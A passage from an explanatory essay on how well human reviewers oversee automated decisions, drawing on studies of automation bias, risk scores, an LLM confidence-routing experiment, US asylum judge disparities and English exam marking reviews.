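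They could also let software grant complaints but not refuse them. This would work for many removed posts, because wrongly restoring one usually does limited harm. It would work badly for threats or racist abuse, because the person who reported the post could lose without a human reviewer having read it.

The six minutes would be well spent on reviewing closed accounts, because the owner of an account has more to lose than the author of a single post and, under present practice, has little chance of getting an outside reviewer to see the evidence.

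## Experiments on people who check a machine's recommendation

Time and a complete file help only if the reviewer can tell a good decision from a bad one. To test this, researchers give people recommendations from a system whose accuracy the researchers know, then count how often people follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Most of these experiments study a human in the loop, who sees the recommendation before any decision takes effect. The results are mostly discouraging, but more mixed than one influential review suggests.

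### Green's survey of oversight policies

That review is by Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Each sets out what people should do when a government uses an algorithm. He sorted them by their main demand:

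- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress discretion, so an official may consult the algorithm but must stay free to depart from it.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. They generally mean that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions invites employers and agencies to add a token reviewer. The other two groups of policy look stronger, but he cites many studies in which people free to overrule an algorithm did so in the wrong cases. He connects this to an irony Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making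 the prediction themselves.

The second criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, its errors affect sentences too. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to show judges at all.

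Oversight also shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigation, although the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to publish a report before using an algorithm for an important decision. The report would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police.

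Several of the 41 policies required agencies or vendors to test the algorithm, but none required testing the algorithm and its human overseers together. Green's proposal would fill this large gap even if he is too pessimistic about reviewers, because the experiments would then show that reviewers do better than he expects.

### Four ways to fail

Reviewers can go wrong in at least four ways:

- accepting wrong advice, which is automation bias;
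- rejecting right advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion;
- following advice selectively, for example by accepting low scores for one ethnic group and questioning them for another;
- approving without looking.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child welfare hotline, treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical of the software should therefore expect them to reject more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

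The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to collect. Green notes that European and British regulators' guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that the decisions are really automated. A low rate is a fair reason to investigate, but no one can tell from it which of the four failures has occurred, or whether any has.

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Half of its 100 mistakes affect men and half affect women. Four reviewers each overrule 50 recommendations, so each has an override rate of 5%.

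| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Right advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and finds half the mistakes | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Finds only the mistakes that affect men | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrules every twentieth case without reading it | about 5 | about 45 | about 860 |
| Reads every file but trusts a bad hunch | 0 | 50 | 850 |

Without a reviewer, the lender would make 900 right decisions, more than it makes with two of these people. A lower override rate would be no more informative, because if the software is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who overrules 1% of its recommendations could be doing a perfect job or clicking at random. A regulator who set a minimum override rate would do harm, because a conscientious reviewer of good software could meet it only by reversing decisions she believed were right.

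For a yes-or-no decision, overruling the machine helps only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong. Checking that requires knowing the right answers.

### Predicting who will be arrested

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how people use such scores, with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The participants predicted how risky defendants were, and some saw an algorithm's prediction first.

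Participants who saw the algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They also couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, which makes it hard to see how they could have known when to overrule it. The score affected their predictions differently by race, raising the risk they saw in Black defendants and lowering the risk they saw in white ones.

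These participants were not judges and never met a defendant. But Green cites studies of real American courts that found similar problems. Judges in several places often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Some of those overrides may have been justified. A judge may detain someone because a witness is frightened, which has little to do with the chance of another arrest. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) treats predicting an arrest and deciding to jail someone as separate tasks for this reason, and an experiment on predictions can only partly test jailing decisions. A racial gap among people with the same score is much harder to justify.

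Seeing a risk score can also change how heavily people weigh risk against other aims. In a later experiment that Green cites, he and Chen found this among 2,140 members of the public who simulated two kinds of government decision. In the pretrial setting, the change widened the racial gap in detention. A reviewer might therefore often disagree with the software's recommendation and still have her priorities changed by the score.

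Professionals can also be misled by a machine's recommendations. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. In medicine, Kiani and colleagues (2020) gave pathologists a deep-learning assistant for telling two kinds of liver cancer apart. Green cites this study as evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgements worse. An insurer therefore can't assume that medical training protects its physicians from being misled by a bad prediction, although these pathologists were making a diagnosis, not deciding whether to pay for care.

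### Recruiters and bankers with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test with professionals to see whether people would stop an unfair system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023 they had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. The same people also received money that tripled in value and chose how much of it to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan. They used these results to train random forests, a fairly old kind of machine-learning model that combines many decision trees.

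The experiment used two versions of the recommendation system for each task. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" version used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software's advice might lead them to discriminate.

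The professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They earned no more with the software than without it, although most would have earned more by always following its recommendations.

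Rejecting right advice was therefore the most common failure here. Yet the little advice they took was enough to change who got chosen:

| Software | Effect on choices between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | Favoured women |
| Fair | No clear preference |
| Generic | Favoured men |

The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians. A reviewer can ignore most of a machine's recommendations and still absorb its bias, even though her low rate of agreement would make her look independent.

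EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim is well supported, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on what it is compared with. A company that automatically hired everyone the generic version preferred would presumably have discriminated more than these professionals did, because they ignored so much of its advice. By ignoring advice, they also lost much of the better system's accuracy.

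Gaudeul and colleagues also asked people beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices, but no more with the software than without it. This is mildly reassuring, because one worry was that prejudiced recruiters would use a fair system's recommendations as a baseline and adjust them more precisely to suit their prejudices.

Participants earned money for picking productive applicants, not for being fair, so someone who took the generic version's advice despite the warning may have noticed the bias but wanted the money. Real recruiters have similar incentives. In interviews after the experiment, 13 of the professionals described themselves as representing their employer, and when its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule the software and for feedback on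 whether their decisions had been right. Recruiters seldom get that feedback, since nobody finds out how a rejected candidate would have done.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Gaudeul and colleagues build in part on experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who looked directly for selective acceptance. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

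Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, since people deferred to the algorithm no more than to the human expert. People may still have weighed the evidence poorly, by trusting both sources too much or too little.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a minority that people often stereotype negatively. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so the prejudice was the participants' own and would have remained without the algorithm.

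Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families claiming childcare benefits. The civil servants showed no automation bias and no selective acceptance. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that reviewers' habits can change.

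### What the hotline staff knew

Green's claim that the "vast majority" of evidence is against human oversight has an important exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A fault in the system made some of the scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Green accepts that they overrode many of the errors.

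The staff probably did better than Green and Chen's online participants because they had more information. They had heard what the caller reported, while the score came from official records. When a caller described a child with broken bones and the family's score was low, the staff could see that the score didn't fit the report.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not allow for that. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the software and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. This made the comparison fair, but it meant that the professionals could help only by reading those facts better than a model trained on hundreds of results, and it would have been surprising if many had done so.

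Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies. (She is not the Vaccaro whose team studied appeals by social media users.) According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the review found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination gained where the AI alone was no better than the people.

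Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from their review. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the software 90%, and the two together 85%. The review would count this as a loss of 5 points because the software alone did better, but the pair is 15 points better than the person alone. More accurate software raises the standard that the pair has to beat, so the loss can grow while the decisions improve. The review does show that adding a human reviewer to an accurate system usually makes decisions somewhat less accurate. An organisation that adds one needs another reason, such as being able to answer for the decision.

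### Language models

The risk scores and random forests in these experiments gave reviewers a number or a grade, while a language model can write several fluent paragraphs about why an applicant is unsuitable. Such an explanation could make wrong advice more persuasive, but it could also make mistakes easier to spot, because a reviewer can check a claim such as "one year of experience" against the CV.

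*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites an experiment called *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which biased hiring recommendations attributed to language models altered people's decisions. This is consistent with the Joint Research Centre's result, but it doesn't show whether people check recommendations from language models better or worse than those from older systems.

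Language models also raise the question of which cases a reviewer sees. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model long since overtaken by newer ones, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up.

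Yorke then applied the common rule of sending an answer to a human if the model's confidence score is below a threshold. With the same threshold, the share of answers sent to a human ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions would review as few as 90 or as many as 4,100 of them. In either case, it could truthfully tell the public that a person checks every decision with a low confidence score.

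Having one set-up check another does not help much either. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but agreement between copies of a model does not prove that the copies are right.

### Which remedies work

The most promising remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green reports that this can improve the decisions people make with algorithms, citing experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). A reviewer who has already written "approve" has to explain to herself why she is changing her mind. The record also lets her employer see how often she drops a right answer after seeing the software's.

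Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation is a laborious remedy, because they have to decide every case in full, which is the work the software was supposed to save. It also requires a screen that hides the recommendation until they have entered their decision. If they can see the score first, they will often copy it.

In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes they made people trust wrong advice more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Lawmakers favor explanations because they assume a reviewer who understands the software will catch its errors, but showing people the workings of a model made them worse at noticing its mistakes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites more recent research and likewise concludes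 that explanations don't reliably stop people from trusting AI too much.

This is a reason to doubt explanations written for reviewers, but not those written for the person affected, who can check them against what she knows. A bank employee who reads that "an outstanding loan reduced the score" has no reason to question it.

Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on software. Those studies don't show how much an extra five minutes would help, and a reviewer who has nothing new to read may still agree with the software. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and according to Green, the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check.

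People also defer less to a machine when they expect to answer to others for the decision, as an elected judge does. But this depends on whom they answer to. A claims reviewer whose manager complains about every approval may be more likely to accept the machine's recommendation to deny a claim.

Allegheny County requires staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval when they override the software's score. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing. It would be fairer to ask staff for a sentence or two of reasons whether they agree or disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend something similar, a box where reviewers justify the decision in their own words.

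An organisation can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones. This measures reviewers more than it improves them, but it shows how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones, which the override rate does not. Suppose a lender plants 40 files with wrong recommendations and 40 with right ones, and a reviewer overrules 10 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones. She has caught 25% of the errors and wrongly overruled 5% of the correct recommendations. At those rates, she would correct 25 mistakes and create 45 new ones across the 1,000 recommendations in the table above.

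Giving a reviewer two planted files that are identical except for the applicant's name would reveal selective acceptance. A log of how long she had each file open would help show whether she looked at it at all. Reviewers who know there are test cases may also become more careful, but that is a guess that would need its own experiment.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only where someone knows the right answer, as with a misread date in a file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that there is often no right answer to whether a shortlist is fair. The software's maker may define fairness with a statistical measure, but a reviewer protecting applicants' rights has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. A lender could therefore score its reviewers fairly easily on whether they notice cleared debts, but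 an employer would struggle to score its reviewers on whether they notice discrimination.

### What changes on appeal

Green also applies these results to appeals. He argues that in most settings a person who intervenes after an automated decision is unlikely to improve it, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. But nearly all his evidence comes from people who saw a recommendation before the decision, usually with no new facts. Appeals differ in two ways that help the reviewer.

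The first is the mix of cases. The invented lender's reviewers reversed 70% of the wrong refusals they saw and 20% of the right ones. With those rates, they reduce the number of wrong decisions only if:

0.7 × share of refusals that are wrong > 0.2 × share of refusals that are right

Reviewers do more good than harm when more than about 22% of the refusals in front of them are wrong. So the same reviewers did harm when they checked every refusal, 20% of which were wrong, and good when they heard only appeals, 33% of which were justified. The improvement depends on wrongly refused people being more likely to appeal than those correctly refused, and vague refusal letters weaken that tendency.

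The other difference is that a complaint may supply a fact the software lacked, as the caller did for the hotline staff. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments come closest to this. Their participants saw a prediction and some evidence against it, and didn't favour the algorithm over a human expert. An appeal with a bank statement attached should be easier to judge than most of the cases in these experiments. An appeal that only insists the software was unfair to a good candidate is much more like those cases, and Green's pessimism is reasonable there.

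Some of these problems probably apply fully to appeals. An employee who hears appeals for the company that issued the refusal has the same loyalties as the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed. A reviewer who finds low scores more believable for some groups may also find complaints from those groups less believable.

It is also harder on appeal to make reviewers decide before they know what the machine recommended. Before a decision takes effect, the software can hide its recommendation, but everybody in an appeal queue has been refused, and the reviewer knows it. An organisation could get round this by adding the appellant's new documents to the file and mixing it in with applications that nobody has decided yet. The reviewer would record a judgement on each one, and only then learn which were appeals and read the appellants' letters. The reviewer would then judge independently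 and the appellants would still be heard, provided that the reviewer is willing to change a judgement after reading the letter.

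## How far human appeal judges and exam markers agree

Reviewers also disagree with one another when no machine has made a recommendation. Someone who appeals a refused loan gets one employee's view of the file, and a colleague might have taken a different view. Lenders and employers rarely publish figures on such disagreement. Researchers know much more about American asylum judges and English exam markers, because large numbers of similar cases go to different people who are supposed to apply the same rules.

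### Two judges in the same court

An immigration judge decides whether someone who fears persecution at home may stay in the United States. The judge hears the applicant in person and decides the claim afresh, even if an asylum officer has already declined to grant it.

Comparing judges is fair only if they hear similar cases. Immigration courts come close to this. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that analyses federal immigration data, explains in *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* that an automated procedure assigns new cases at random among the judges of each court. Each judge should therefore get about the same mix of strong and weak claims. Luck still produces small gaps in grant rates. If two judges applied the same standard, granted 40% of claims on average and decided 200 cases each, their rates would differ by more than ten percentage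 points only about 4% of the time.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found far larger gaps in about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. In Miami, one judge granted 3% of asylum claims and another granted 75%. The study concluded that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk assigns the case to an official.

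If those two Miami judges had heard the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 72 of them. The true number could be higher, because even two judges who each grant 40% of claims could be granting them to entirely different people. Assuming each claim has one right answer, one of the judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate would be at least 36%. We can't tell from the grant rates which judge made more mistakes.

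Gaps between cities are harder to interpret because cases are randomly assigned only within a court. According to ABA Journal's *Study*, a Chinese applicant had a 76% chance of winning in Orlando and a 7% chance in Atlanta. But TRAC points out that some courts have more applicants in custody or from particular countries. *Refugee Roulette* also found that having a lawyer strongly affected an applicant's chances, though lawyers may prefer to take stronger claims.

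Within a court, more of the gap in grant rates must come from the judges. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges, possibly because more of them had worked for organisations that represented immigrants or the poor. Applicants often can't prove what happened to them in another country, so the judge has to decide how far to believe them, and two conscientious judges with different careers may decide differently.

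Recent figures show gaps just as wide. Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which reproduces TRAC's analysis, reports that individual judges' denial rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3% to 91.6% over the six years to September 2024. The range probably overstates how differently two judges would have treated the same person, because it compares the court's two most extreme judges, who may not have sat in the same years or heard the same share of detained applicants. TRAC also reports that one Houston judge denied 150 of 152 claims between October 2020 and June 2026, when judges nationally denied 62.9%. Her Houston colleagues would be a better comparison, because they draw from the same pool of cases.

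Before *Refugee Roulette* reported disparities in asylum decisions, lawyers had complained for decades about similar gaps between the judges who hear appeals over Social Security disability benefits. The law professor Margaret Taylor subtitled her reply to the study "The Deja vu of Decisional Disparities in Agency Adjudication".

### Judges who agree because they refuse nearly everyone

Since 2024, an applicant's chances have depended heavily on the date of the decision as well as the judge. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) found that judges granted asylum to 38.2% of applicants in August 2024 and 19.2% in August 2025, a decline that began under President Biden. By June 2026 judges were denying 94% of claims, up from 50% two years earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026).

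Ordinary disagreement between judges can't explain such a large shift in the average. Turnover among the judges may explain part of it. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that more than 200 left or lost their jobs in 2025 and early 2026, and that the administration removed judges with high grant rates. Unlike federal judges, immigration judges aren't protected from dismissal by the president. The cases have probably changed too. Emma Tuohy, an immigration lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that denial rates had always been higher among detained applicants, whose numbers were rising. Changes in the law could also matter, and the national totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

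Asylum judges almost certainly agree more often than they used to. Two judges who each deny 94% of claims can disagree on at most 12% of cases, while two who each deny half could disagree on all of them. But more agreement does not help genuine refugees whose claims are denied. A company could likewise make its reviewers perfectly consistent by telling them to reject every appeal, so agreement is a poor goal unless somebody also checks that the decisions are right.

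In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues used machine learning to predict the final outcomes of asylum cases early on, and they worry that this predictability is unjust. Some of it may be harmless, since people from a country at war tend to have stronger claims. But if the predictions depend largely on who the judge is, the evidence at the hearing matters less than it should.

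### The grade a senior examiner would give

Asylum researchers can't give one applicant to two judges and compare the results, but exam boards in England do something similar every summer with GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16, and A levels, which many take at 18. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose sample answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software mixes these samples in with ordinary answers, typically as about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner marks them without knowing which they are.

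*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), a study for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used 16.4 million such checks, nearly all of them on sample answers, to estimate the probability that a student would receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would produce. It ranged from 96% for one mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The probability was lower for single exam papers than for whole qualifications. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports single-paper figures of more than 85% in physics, French and Spanish, just over 62% in history, and about half in English literature.

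Results for whole qualifications are more reliable than those for single papers because a generous marker on one paper can offset a harsh marker on another. If three equally weighted papers each have a typical marking error of 2% of their marks, and the errors are independent, the typical error for the qualification is about 1.2% (2 divided by the square root of 3).

Grading mistakes are usually small. In every qualification that Rhead and colleagues examined, at least 95% of students would receive the definitive grade or one next to it. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of Ofqual, rightly argues in *Exam marking consistency* that if the exact grade has a 50% chance of being the definitive one, you might as well toss a coin to find out whether it is. Ofqual told Parliament in 2025 that marking was generally good and about as consistent as in other countries.

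A pupil who gets a 3 instead of a 4 in GCSE English may have to take the exam again. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported in August 2026 on research attributing that many resits to who had marked the paper. Presumably some pupils also passed when a senior examiner would have failed them, but they have no reason to appeal.

The definitive mark is itself an opinion. Two good examiners might give an essay on *Macbeth* 14 and 16 out of 20, both with sound reasons, and the check would count one of those marks as inconsistent. Rhead and colleagues therefore call their measure stringent and say the probabilities would be higher if they could count every legitimate mark as correct.

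### Correcting a mistake without swapping opinions

A student who thinks her mark is wrong can ask her school to request a review. Ofqual (2019) says that an exam board must correct a wrong mark but should not replace one legitimate mark with another. A *Macbeth* essay given a legitimate 14 should therefore keep that mark even if the reviewer would have given it 16, but if the first examiner overlooked the last page, the reviewer should award the missing marks.

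The rule protects students who don't appeal. Without it, only students whose schools asked for a review, which can cost money, would get a second opinion. Those just below a grade boundary would have the most to gain. Some teachers quoted in Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) called requesting a review for such students a "one way bet".

According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades awarded in summer 2025, and about 24% of the challenged grades changed. At GCSE, 58,500 grades went up and about 230 went down, although about 30% of the GCSE marks that changed went down. This difference can arise because a student one mark below a grade boundary goes up a grade if she gains a mark, but usually keeps her grade if she loses one.

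Examiners find it hard to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. In 2014, more than 80% of the mark changes after reviews fell within the range that exam boards accept as normal variation. Some of these changes corrected real errors, such as a missed point worth one mark. Others probably reflected a different examiner's opinion.

Ofqual also asked 31 reviewing examiners how they carried out reviews. Twenty-eight said they would leave a mark unchanged if they could justify it. Yet 12 agreed that a review was basically a re-mark, in which their own mark replaced the original, and 12 disagreed. Ofqual concluded that students might face "an element of examiner lottery". A written standard of review does little to make reviews consistent if reviewers understand it differently.

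### Should the reviewer see the first mark?

Earlier studies had found strong signs of anchoring. In 1979, Murphy gave senior examiners 100 marked scripts and 100 from which he had removed the marks and comments. Their marks differed from the original marks by an average of 2.74 when they could see the originals and 5.51 when they couldn't. A mark further from the original isn't necessarily closer to the right one, so these results don't show that reviewers should work blind.

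In its 2015 study, Ofqual tested this with 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exams. Schools had challenged the marks on all of these scripts the year before. To estimate the right mark for each script, Ofqual averaged the marks that several examiners had given it without seeing the original. It then compared four methods:

| Method | Examiner sees first mark | Marks left unchanged, in one of the exams | Closeness to the estimated right mark |
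|---|---|---|---|
| Check the first marking for faults | Yes | 25% | Second best |
| Check for faults, but ignore changes of up to 3 marks | Yes | 87% | Worse than an ordinary check |
| One blind re-mark | No | 14% | Worse than an ordinary check |
| Two blind re-marks, then a discussion | No | 16% | Best |

The original marks were exactly right for 18% of scripts and within two marks for 74%. When two examiners marked blind and discussed their marks, these figures rose to 28% and 86%. An ordinary check for faults scored only about five or six percentage points below the best method.

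A single blind re-mark performed disappointingly, although it sounds like the most independent method. None of the 31 examiners who answered Ofqual's questions chose it as the best. The comparison was slightly biased in its favour, because Ofqual estimated the correct mark by averaging marks that included each examiner's blind mark. Double marking benefited from the same bias, which may explain part of its small lead over an ordinary check.

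An examiner who re-marks a script blind can misread a word or miss a correct point, just as the first examiner could, and her mark then replaces the original. An examiner who can see the first marker's ticks and comments has some protection against such slips, because the final mark draws on two people's work. If two independent marks each have a typical error of 4, their average has a typical error of about 2.8, while a blind re-mark that replaces the first mark still has a typical error of 4.

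The single blind re-mark did worst on the exam with the longest answers, where examiners had the most room for interpretation. Fresh review by one person may therefore make decisions less consistent in the cases where people most want another opinion, such as whether to believe an asylum seeker or whether a job applicant is resourceful.

The method of ignoring small changes made marks much more stable, but it also discarded corrections, because its fixed limit of three marks applied equally to a missed tick and a difference of opinion. Ofqual decided that telling them apart required an examiner's judgement.

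These results may not apply in the same way when a machine made the first decision. Human markers make varied mistakes, so a second person's view often cancels some of them out. Software that misreads one date format will misread it on every CV that uses it, and a reviewer who leans towards the software's decision will repeat the mistake each time. Seeing the first decision is therefore riskier when the errors are systematic, which strengthens the case for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would resemble Ofqual's most accurate method, except that one of the two opinions would come from the software.

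Examiners' feelings may affect reviews too. In one of the exams, they lowered 38% of marks in the experiment, compared with 23% in earlier reviews of the same scripts that had affected real students. Ofqual suggests that examiners may be reluctant to lower a mark when a student will suffer for it, though it also considered whether they had become stricter in the months between the reviews. Such sympathy makes appeals kinder, but it is unfair to students whose schools never ask for a review.

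### What an inconsistent appeal can still correct

Reviewers can correct many wrong decisions even if they often disagree with each other. About 72,600 GCSE, AS and A-level grades rose after reviews in summer 2025. Some rose because the reviewer was more generous, but others rose because the original marker had overlooked part of an answer, and nobody would have found that mistake without a review.

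Outside appeals can do more because they may bring in new facts. For years, Britain's independent tribunals have ruled for the claimant in more than half of the disability benefit appeals they hear. As with American health insurers, that is not the share of all refusals that were wrong. A hearing can reveal facts that a form leaves out. Suppose a claimant has truthfully written that she can walk 200 metres, but when a tribunal member asks what happens next, she explains that she has to lie down for an hour. An official who had only the form could have followed every rule and still reached the wrong decision.

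An exam script, by contrast, already contains everything the examiner may consider. Ofqual's findings are therefore most relevant to appeals in which someone rereads the same file. If the appellant has new evidence, such as a bank statement or an explanation that a bridge was closed, a fresh decision has an advantage that the experiment couldn't measure. The reviewer should have the power to act on that evidence, even if the first decision was reasonable at the time.

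A hearing can also be better than none even when judges are inconsistent. An applicant turned down by an asylum officer would rather go before the Miami judge who granted 3% of claims than have no hearing. She would still have good reason to resent that the judge in the next courtroom granted 75%.

### What would make reviewers more consistent

The most obvious remedy is to have more than one person decide. If 80% of a court's judges would grant a particular claim, a single judge picked at random grants it 80% of the time, and a majority of three judges grants it about 90% of the time. If the court's judges are evenly split on the claim, a panel of three doesn't help, because the outcome is still 50–50. Panels help most when one judge holds an unusual view, but a panel of three takes roughly three times as many judges' hours.

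The evidence for double marking has weakened over time. Ofqual's *Review of double marking research* found strong support in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s, but newer research suggests that a second marker makes marks only slightly more reliable. Double marking also takes a lot of examiners' time. In Ofqual's 2015 experiment, two examiners spent about six minutes discussing each script, or 12 minutes between them. Exam boards received about 487,500 requests for reviews of marking in summer 2025, so at that rate the discussions alone would take around 97,500 hours. It would make more sense to reserve double marking for decisions with serious consequences or cases close to the threshold.

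Written reasons are cheaper and make decisions easier to review. An examiner's comments show the next examiner which points earned marks, and reasons for refusing asylum give the applicant something specific to challenge. But written reasons may not make decisions more consistent, because a strict judge and a lenient one can both write persuasive reasons. They are most useful when an independent body will read them. *Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and more effective, independent appeals. It does not recommend quotas for how many claims a judge should grant, which would force a judge who had reached her quota to refuse the next genuine refugee.

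Auditing reviewers is probably a better use of resources than double marking or written reasons alone. Exam boards already retrain examiners whose marks differ too much from the definitive marks, or stop them from marking, and they need to check only a small share of each examiner's work. A lender could audit its reviewers in the same way by planting files for which the right decision is known. Asylum claims have no answer key, but a court could give several judges the same recorded hearing and publish how often they disagreed. This would take some of the judges' time but wouldn't affect anyone's case. It would also measure disagreement directly, whereas differences in grant rates show only the minimum amount of disagreement.

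Software could also provide the second mark. Ofqual (2026) sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train new markers, but warns that its performance can vary between demographic groups and that its use raises transparency problems. To avoid automation bias, an examiner could mark each script first without seeing the software's mark. A second examiner would then review any script on which the two marks were far apart. If one script in ten needed this review, the exam board would need a tenth of the extra marking that full double marking requires. Exam boards would still have to test whether the software flagged the right scripts. It would miss any mistake it shared with the first examiner, which is a real danger if it was trained on examiners' past marking decisions.
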